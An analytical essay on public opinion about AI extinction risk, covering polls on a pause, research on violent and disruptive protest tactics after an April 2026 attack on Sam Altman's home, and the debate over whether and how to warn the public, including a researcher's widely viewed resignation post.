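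In a 2025 YouGov survey, 53 percent of American adults said AI would probably destroy humanity. That share of roughly 260 million adults is almost 140 million people, so the belief is no longer confined to researchers and readers of long online essays. But people don't always feel strongly about the views they give pollsters. In the same survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Most of those who expected AI to destroy humanity presumably carried on with their lives.

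### Polls on a pause or a ban

Restrictions on AI are popular. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October 2026 that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China, so competition with China, the main argument against slowing down, may persuade fewer voters than politicians assume.

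Polls that mention superintelligence also find support for limits. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building it. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that about two thirds of voters support a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

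CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, by contrast, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone could consistently want slower progress on ordinary AI and no superintelligence. But people may also support a bill in a poll without having thought about what they would give up, and opponents would remind them of this during a real campaign.

People who support a ban may not support every way of enforcing it. A voter who likes the Sanders and Casar bill may expect inspections and fines, and has given no opinion on bombing a data center in a country that never signed a treaty. Advocates can truthfully say that the public wants superintelligence stopped, but these polls don't show that it accepts a risk of war.

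### Polls on political violence

Estimates of how many Americans approve of political violence depend heavily on the question. YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) surveyed 1,115 adult citizens in late April, about two weeks after the attack on Altman's home and days after a shooting outside the White House Correspondents' Dinner. PRRI's *Americans Point to Political Leaders’ Failing to Condemn Their Followers’ Violent Rhetoric* (2026) describes a survey of more than 5,500 adults from late 2025.

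| What people agreed with | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| "True American patriots" may have to resort to violence to save the country | 20% | PRRI |
| Physical violence can be justified to protect the country from radical extremists | 19% | YouGov |
| Citizens' violence can be justified to hold politicians accountable | 13% | YouGov |
| Political allies can be justified in destroying property | 7% | PRRI |
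| Political allies can be justified in killing an opponent | 5% | PRRI |
| They might personally use violence to hold politicians accountable | 5% | YouGov |

Approval is lower for specific acts than for violence in general. A person who agrees that patriots may need to fight could be thinking of 1776 or of an imagined dictatorship. When asked about using violence to hold politicians accountable, 65 percent said it was never justified, and the rest were unsure or declined to answer. Breaking the law for the same purpose was more acceptable, with 29 percent saying it could be justified and 48 percent saying it never was. Groups such as Stop AI that block entrances without hurting anyone therefore have more potential sympathy than an attacker does, though still from a minority.

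The political scientist Ryan Kennedy tested what people mean when they answer yes to poll questions about political violence. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), published by IDEA, a democracy institute at Ohio State University, describes how an AI interviewer asked yes-or-no questions from earlier polls, then asked people to explain their answers. Most who had said yes had misunderstood the question. Some took "force" to mean legal pressure, and others were thinking of soldiers acting as police or of historical struggles abroad. When pollsters ask directly about recent attacks in the United States, only around 3 percent of respondents express support.

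Kennedy also blames people who answer online polls carelessly. If 4 percent of respondents picked yes or no at random, they would add about two percentage points to the yes answers. That hardly matters when half the public agrees with something, but it could account for much of a 5 percent result.

His method may have shaped people's opinions as well as revealing them, as IDEA acknowledges. Answers became more polarized after the AI interviewer clarified the questions, and some people may have hidden their approval once they had to explain it. Closed questions probably overstate support for violence, but nobody can say exactly by how much.

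Young adults were more tolerant of violence than older Americans in PRRI's survey. People under 30 were 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to reject the specific acts completely. None of the questions in the table mentioned AI, so we can't tell from them whether people who reject violence would make an exception for an executive whose company they feared.

### Sympathy for the attack on Altman

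Some people did seem to approve of the violence. According to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026), the social media reaction to the attack on Altman's home, and to the shooting in Indianapolis that month, "seemed to revel in it." The article cited angry comments on Instagram. Others, including the main protest groups, condemned the attack on Altman's home.

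Comments like these show that some people will publicly express sympathy for an attack, but not how many people feel it. If 3 percent of American adults approved, or about 7.8 million people, and one in a thousand of them posted a comment, there would be 7,800 approving comments. Anyone reading them might conclude that much of the country approved. Angry people are also more likely to comment than indifferent ones, and some of the comments may have been jokes.

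A poll about an earlier killing suggests that real sympathy can still exceed 3 percent when the victim represents a hated industry. In December 2024, Emerson College asked voters about the killing of Brian Thompson, the health insurance executive. Seventeen percent considered the killer's actions acceptable, as did 41 percent of those under 30. The younger group was small, so its figure is imprecise, but the comments about Altman probably reflect the views of more than a few extreme people.

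Sympathizers may not have cared about extinction either. The New Republic links their mood to fears about jobs, electricity bills and rich executives. It cites a Gallup survey in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 percent.

### What militant tactics do to a movement

Militants might accept being disliked if their tactics brought their cause closer to success. Researchers have mostly tested the narrower question of whether such tactics gain or lose public support.

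In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments in which people read about protesters who used either moderate or extreme tactics. The movements included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The extreme tactics were harmful or highly disruptive acts, such as vandalizing property or blocking a highway. They reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five. Readers thought the acts immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less. This happened largely regardless of their prior views on the issue.

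The results also apply to nonviolent groups, since blocking a highway counted as extreme. Stop AI might lose support by blockading an office, even if nobody got hurt.

A militant group may nevertheless increase support for a moderate one in the same movement. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this "radical flank effect" in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about another group in the movement that used radical tactics, such as violence or destroying property. The moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

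The two sets of experiments are compatible because the first measured how the tactics affect the movement that uses them, and the second measured how they affect a peaceful group with the same cause. A blockade by Stop AI could make Stop AI less popular and PauseAI more popular.

For this to work, the public has to tell the groups apart. Participants in the experiments read clear descriptions of two separate organizations. In real life, opponents call everyone who fears extinction a "doomer", and after the attack on Altman's home, reporters noted that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's chat server. That may have made PauseAI look more like a group with a violent follower than a reasonable alternative. The best evidence from outside the laboratory also concerns disruption, not violence. A survey that followed more than 1,400 people in Britain found that, after the climate group Just Stop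 Oil disrupted a motorway in 2022, greater awareness of the group was linked to greater support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth.

Ali Orazani and colleagues combined many such experiments in a 2021 meta-analysis. Participants typically read news reports about real or invented protests, then rated the cause. Nonviolent protest increased support by a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25). This means that a randomly chosen person who had read about a nonviolent protest would be more supportive than one from the comparison group about 57 percent of the time.

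The effect of violent protest was *d* = −0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12. The data are consistent with a modest loss of support, no change or a slight gain. Advocates who say that violence always turns people against a cause are claiming more than this analysis found. But a violent movement would miss the gain in support it could have made through peaceful protest.

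Evidence from real events matters because reading an invented news report is very different from living near a riot. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Newspapers and politicians paid more attention to civil rights after peaceful protests, especially when the police or white mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, their attention moved toward crime and disorder.

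Places with violent protests may differ from other places in ways that also affect how people vote. To account for this, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. Rain keeps people indoors, so some areas had less violence for reasons unrelated to politics. He estimated that violent protests moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency.

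That range is wide, and the method works only if rain affected the November vote through the protests alone. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, and regions differ politically. By contrast, Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that after the 1992 riot in Los Angeles, local voters became more willing to fund public schools. Violence can apparently win sympathy when many people already think the grievance is just. A riot by thousands of people is also a poor model for an attack by one man with a firebomb who represents nobody else.

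Critics of this research suspect publication bias, since few academics would want to write a paper showing that violent protest works and few reviewers would want to approve it. The suspicion is reasonable, although the Los Angeles study shows that such findings do get published. Most of the experiments also measure opinions within minutes of participants reading a story. People may forget their disgust within a month, or they may remember the issue but forget who raised it.

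The most serious objection is that surveys of sympathy don't measure intimidation. A violent group can be hated and still get what it wants by frightening people into giving way. Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer studied attacks on American abortion providers between 1973 and 2003 and found that the violence reduced abortion services in the places attacked. The overall effect was much smaller, because many women traveled to clinics elsewhere. AI research could similarly shift to a frightened company's rivals.

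## Whether to speak publicly of human extinction

Few people who fear extinction from AI attack anyone, but public warnings now reach many millions of people, a handful of whom may be dangerous. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, executives, officials and commentators asked people to talk about AI differently. Other critics dislike talk of extinction because they think it is false or serves the AI companies. Some people who believe in the danger would also prefer to say less about it.

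These critics want different things, but none of those discussed below asks for a legal ban on predicting extinction. Editors, employers and funders could discourage such predictions. Critics could instead ask only that people describe the danger with less drama or more evidence.

### What American law forbids

A ban would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States. The main precedent is the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in Brandenburg v. Ohio. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had told a rally that there might have to be "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence for political ends, but the Court threw out the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if he intends to produce "imminent lawless action" and his words are likely to produce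 it.

The Court has applied this rule strictly. In 1973 it protected an antiwar protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because he was not calling for imminent action. In 1982 it protected Charles Evers, a civil rights leader who had threatened to break the necks of people who ignored a boycott. Some violence occurred, but only weeks or months after his speech.

A prediction that superintelligence will kill everyone doesn't urge anyone to commit a crime, so the government can't punish it as incitement. Even an essay arguing that violence against AI companies would be justified would normally be legal. But someone who urged an angry crowd outside an executive's house to burn it down could be punished for incitement. Separate laws cover threats and attempts to recruit someone for a crime.

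The First Amendment restrains only the government. A newspaper, an employer or a social media company may refuse to carry warnings about extinction, so critics can limit what the public hears without changing the law.

### Calls for calm after the April attack

Altman wrote on the day of the attack that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics," Platformer reported. But in the same post he called the public's fear of AI "justified" and welcomed good-faith criticism.

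Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences," as Angelo reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (2026). He complained about two extremes, the people who promise everyone a life of painting watercolors at the beach and the "doomers" who take a dark view of humanity. He wanted the industry to explain the benefits of AI better, which would discourage the warnings mainly by making them less prominent.

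Others blamed advocates directly. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it was wrong to blame the field. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme acts, and he wanted the field to work constantly to prevent this.

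*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) makes the most careful case for restraint. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who believe the end is near will take greater risks and may decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. The Islamic State used a vision of the end of the world to recruit followers and excuse its brutality. White supremacists who call themselves accelerationists (unrelated to the people who want faster AI) have attacked infrastructure to hasten the collapse of society. Abrams says AI leaders must be open about the risks but should avoid "doomerism" and rely on "facts and not fear."

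A 2022 poll she cites weakens her argument. It found that nearly 40 percent of Americans, which would be roughly 100 million adults, believed they were living in the end times. Hardly any of them have attacked anyone, so apocalyptic belief by itself must be a very weak cause of violence. The Islamic State also ordered its followers to kill, whereas the main groups that warn about AI forbid violence.

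Her advice is also hard to follow when someone's honest opinion is frightening. Even if Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of more than 10 percent calmly, anyone who believed him would still be afraid.

### Stochastic terrorism

Some critics call warnings of human extinction from AI stochastic terrorism, meaning hostile public speech that makes violence by some unknown listener likely, even if the speaker never calls for it. People who use the term often cite George Tiller, a Kansas doctor who performed abortions and was murdered by an anti-abortion extremist in 2009. The television host Bill O'Reilly had repeatedly called him "Tiller the baby killer." O'Reilly never told anyone to shoot Tiller, and nobody has shown that his program caused the murder.

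The charge is serious because a warning heard by enough people can make an attack likely even if each listener is very unlikely to commit one. To use invented numbers, if a warning reaches 10 million people and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of attacking someone because of it, the chance of at least one attack is about 63 percent. The speaker could then have known that somebody would probably commit an attack, even without knowing who.

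The same calculation would make it wrong to say almost anything that enough people hear, including campaign speeches and accurate news reports. It also leaves out the good a warning may do. If the warning led governments to cut the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would not count this benefit, so people can't judge the charge without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

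Yudkowsky replied after the April attack that society shouldn't let speech about important matters be "held hostage to the whim of any madman." He thinks a movement's leaders should ask their followers to behave, but can't succeed every time, given how common mental illness is. He grants that it makes sense to penalize a movement that seems to gain from violence, even when its leaders condemn it, because otherwise leaders could send out assassins and then disown them. But he thinks penalizing the movement has gone too far when its leaders are begging for peace and some of their opponents are taunting their followers to attack.

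This is a good answer to anyone who wants advocates to be silent, but Altman and Abrams asked for something milder. Advocates can stop calling executives murderers without weakening their warning that AI may kill everyone. The Stop AI founder who wanted OpenAI's leaders charged with attempted murder gave listeners someone to hate, as O'Reilly did.

### The executives' own warnings

AI executives have issued many of the same warnings. According to Platformer, Elon Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon." Gizmodo quotes Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "there will be great companies" in the meantime. He later described the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us." Gizmodo concludes that the executives "were the doomers," at least when it was convenient.

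The suspect in the April attack may have been following public warnings about AI. According to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, the document that police say he was carrying quoted an essay by Dario Amodei and referred to his estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly. The article doesn't blame Amodei, but it calls for everyone to tone down the rhetoric while continuing to discuss the concerns.

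The executives' inconsistency doesn't make their advice wrong. If frightening speech really does cause attacks, they should soften theirs too.

Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, says it is unclear what AI executives could honestly say to calm people down, since they are more convinced than ever that very powerful AI is coming within a few years. Altman urged people to work through the democratic process, but OpenAI lobbied against a California bill that would have set safety standards for the largest AI models and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its own liability. Platformer argues that people who think they can control AI companies through votes and laws will be much less likely to turn to violence. If so, an open political argument about extinction might plausibly prevent some attacks, though nobody has tested this.

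### Whether the warnings serve the industry

In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Natasha Lennard, writing in The Intercept, found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms (*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, 2026). She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes, and she didn't think it mattered whether the executives were sincere.

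Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an article in the British magazine Prospect, that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He complains that journalists treat people who build AI as the best judges of what it will do. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball would rather challenge the whole story than argue about the percentages.

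Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the executives' warnings a "human extinction humble brag". On this reading, the warnings imply that a product capable of wiping out humanity must be very powerful, and therefore that the company selling it is worth investing in.

AI companies do have this incentive, but it doesn't explain the belief very well, and a warning can be true even if the speaker profits from it. People were warning about superintelligence before these companies existed, and Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. Lennard notes that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings, though a sales pitch should raise them. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off that round, left two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

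Lennard and Ball want to discourage the industry's version of the story and direct attention elsewhere. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes a similar complaint in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She says AI companies are telling people to "look over here" to distract them from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

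### Testing the distraction claim

If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments during 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

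Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

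| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

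Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all were false, about three would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so the researchers also applied a stricter test. The one result that supports the distraction claim, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, just missed the stricter threshold and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

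The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They can't show what years of such headlines would do, and they provide little evidence about institutions. A legislative committee with time for only one bill has to choose between two dangers, even if its members worry about both. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that the experiments leave open how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

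AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction distracted policymakers. It says that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had written. A few months later, according to AlgorithmWatch, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

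This sequence fits the distraction claim but doesn't prove it. France, Germany and Italy also wanted lighter rules that autumn, largely to help their own AI companies, and might have won concessions even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps and finds problems with each. If executives influence regulation, for instance, the reason may be their companies' wealth rather than anyone's fear of extinction. The paper adds that AI companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to agree not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The paper treats these agreements as a sign that the company wanted to limit discussion of every kind of harm.

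### Information hazards

People who believe in the danger have their own reasons to be cautious about discussing it publicly. In 2011 Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information, such as a recipe for a dangerous virus, will cause harm or help someone to cause it. He also described an "attention hazard", the risk of drawing dangerous people's attention to an idea that is already public but that they had overlooked. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading associate of Osama bin Laden, wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make.

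Warnings about superintelligence may have had a similar effect, since they helped inspire Altman to found OpenAI. An older precedent dates from 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American bomb program, but Germany never came close to building a bomb.

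The worry that public warnings would draw attention to AI was a much better reason for silence twenty years ago. AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and governments already know that AI matters. Concern about information hazards is still a good reason for researchers to withhold a new method for making AI more powerful, but a much weaker reason to withhold a warning.

The effect of a warning also depends on its content. A general who hears that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world may want to build it quickly. He has less reason to race if he hears that it would kill everyone regardless of who built it, as MIRI argues, but he may believe only the part about its power and ignore the danger.

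### Despair, and more persuasive subjects

Another worry is that frightening people makes them give up. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, partly as an April Fools' joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He meant that people should keep improving humanity's chances of survival, however poor, but some readers found the post demoralizing.

Research on frightening messages in other fields is more encouraging. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles on such messages, many of them about health. The messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behavior in the desired direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, and they worked better when they told people what they could do. People who fear superintelligence can write to a legislator, but that is a much less direct remedy than quitting smoking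 is for someone who fears lung cancer.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues accept that AI could cause extinction but advise campaigners to talk about other things. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. They suggest that existing advocates are unusual in that thoughts of extinction moved them to act.

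The researchers tested this advice on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst, although existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

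The method forces people to choose between messages, so one theme must rank last even if all six would persuade them. Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote that three years of warnings about extinction had not produced mass mobilization. That judgment looked weaker in September 2026, when Coxon's warning reached a huge audience, though people who read a post don't necessarily join a campaign.

Their strategy is not fully honest if campaigners talk about jobs while worrying mainly about extinction. Voters who later learned the real motive might feel used. The strategy could also produce the wrong laws. Rules to protect children from chatbots may be well worth having, but a company could obey all of them and still build superintelligence.

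### How bluntly to state the danger

Believers also disagree about how strongly to state their views. Amodei wrote in early 2026 that people should discuss the risks in a "sober, fact-based" way. Trippenbach and colleagues think a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, catches people's attention but then makes them defensive. Soares argued in 2025 that advocates should say what they believe, plainly and without embarrassment, because listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of his views.

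According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. If they are right, the public has been hearing milder opinions than many senior staff hold.

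Vague language can also exaggerate. A person might say "AI could kill us all" whether he puts the chance at 1 percent or 90 percent. Hamiel cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but "could not rule out the possibility." He thinks readers take such statements to mean that extinction is fairly likely. He wants anyone who predicts extinction to explain exactly how it would happen.

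Giving a probability of extinction is clearer than saying that AI "could" cause it, but readers may assume a precision that nobody has. The most honest form is probably a range, with the reasons for it and a statement that it is a guess. This is harder to fit into a headline, and journalists may report only the numbers.

Hamiel's demand for a detailed scenario is reasonable up to a point. A beginner who plays chess against Stockfish can be sure he will lose even though he doesn't know which moves will beat him. But strong chess programs have won thousands of games, while nobody has seen a superintelligence, so advocates owe the public more explanation than the chess comparison provides.

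### The case for candor

The moral argument for speaking openly is that people have a right to know about a danger that others impose on them. Mountaineers choose their own risks, but nobody asked the world's eight billion people whether they wanted a few companies to build something that the companies' own leaders think could kill everyone.

Governments already recognize a right to know about more ordinary dangers. In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Two years later the US Congress required companies to tell local communities which hazardous chemicals they were storing. Neighbors can't veto a factory, but they can complain, prepare for an accident or move away. Nobody could move away from a superintelligence, so complaint and political action matter more.

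In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted AI companies to stop using agreements that barred staff from criticizing the companies over risks, and to let staff raise concerns publicly when no adequate private channel existed.

Speaking openly also has a political purpose. A treaty that halted the development of superintelligence would limit the growth of an enormous industry, and might commit the countries that signed it to sanctions or war. A democratic government can't fairly ask voters to accept this without telling them why. If it gave them a more comfortable reason, such as saving electricity, voters would probably abandon the policy once it became expensive.

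Opponents can reply that a right to know about dangers doesn't include a right to hear every expert's guess. Inspectors can't measure the chance of extinction the way they measure the chemicals in a factory. A false alarm would frighten people for nothing and might lead to harmful laws. Advocates should therefore say how uncertain they are and publish the best objections to their view. But this objection concerns how to warn people, and it doesn't justify hiding the fact that many of AI's builders are afraid.

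### The reaction to Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who is 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026, writing that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure the researchers were under, though he did not call it fake.

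His post had more than 150 million views within two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier resignation announcements. Jan Leike's announcement in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic had about one million in its first 48 hours. View counts can include the same person several times, but the difference is still very large.

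Politicians also responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell." In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

The critics mostly wanted Coxon to say more. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon identified no project to shut down, proposed no law and gave no examples of reckless decisions. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear," which she thought would lead to "terrible policy." Another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, observed that he had revealed no secret information about either company. Forlini still thought the post might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

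The critics are right that Coxon gave regulators little to act on. But his main claim was that people inside the companies were afraid, and colleagues who still worked at Anthropic confirmed this under their own names. Hubinger also admitted that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Voters and legislators can use that information even without internal documents, although it shows only what the researchers believe.

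Speaking candidly can also make people angry at the speaker. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport treated Hubinger's admission as a threat. A company's lawyers might conclude that its researchers should say nothing, and the public would then know less.

The size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that his warning was better than Leike's or Sharma's. Lichtenberg mentions what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The audience had also changed. In the first months of 2026 most Americans came to oppose new data centers, and by September, 77 percent told pollsters they were worried about rising electricity bills. Anger about present harms may have made people more willing to listen to a warning about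 extinction, so the two concerns can reinforce each other.

### Whether warnings inform people

Warnings can change opinions quickly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had 815 Americans read articles about AI. Most read neutral explanations, some of which used humanlike terms such as "think" and "decide". These terms made little or no difference to what people thought about AI, but the 97 participants who read articles about its dangers changed their views substantially. Softer wording may therefore matter less than critics of the rhetoric hope, though the experiment didn't compare calm and alarming versions of the same warning.

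A survey at Harvard in March 2026 measured the effect of a live event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why superintelligence would threaten humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI did, because they learn from human writing. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after.

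According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The event had the most effect on the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine of whom raised their estimate while none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

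These results are weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, only half of them completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group. Soares was also one of the survey's two authors, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, even though their answers were anonymous.

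Survey respondents also became more confident in their estimates, especially the newcomers, whose confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that the audience had gained clarity, but it could equally mean that an hour with one persuasive speaker made people overconfident. To tell the difference, researchers would have to check whether the audience could explain the main objections to Soares's argument and whether people still held their new opinions a few months later.
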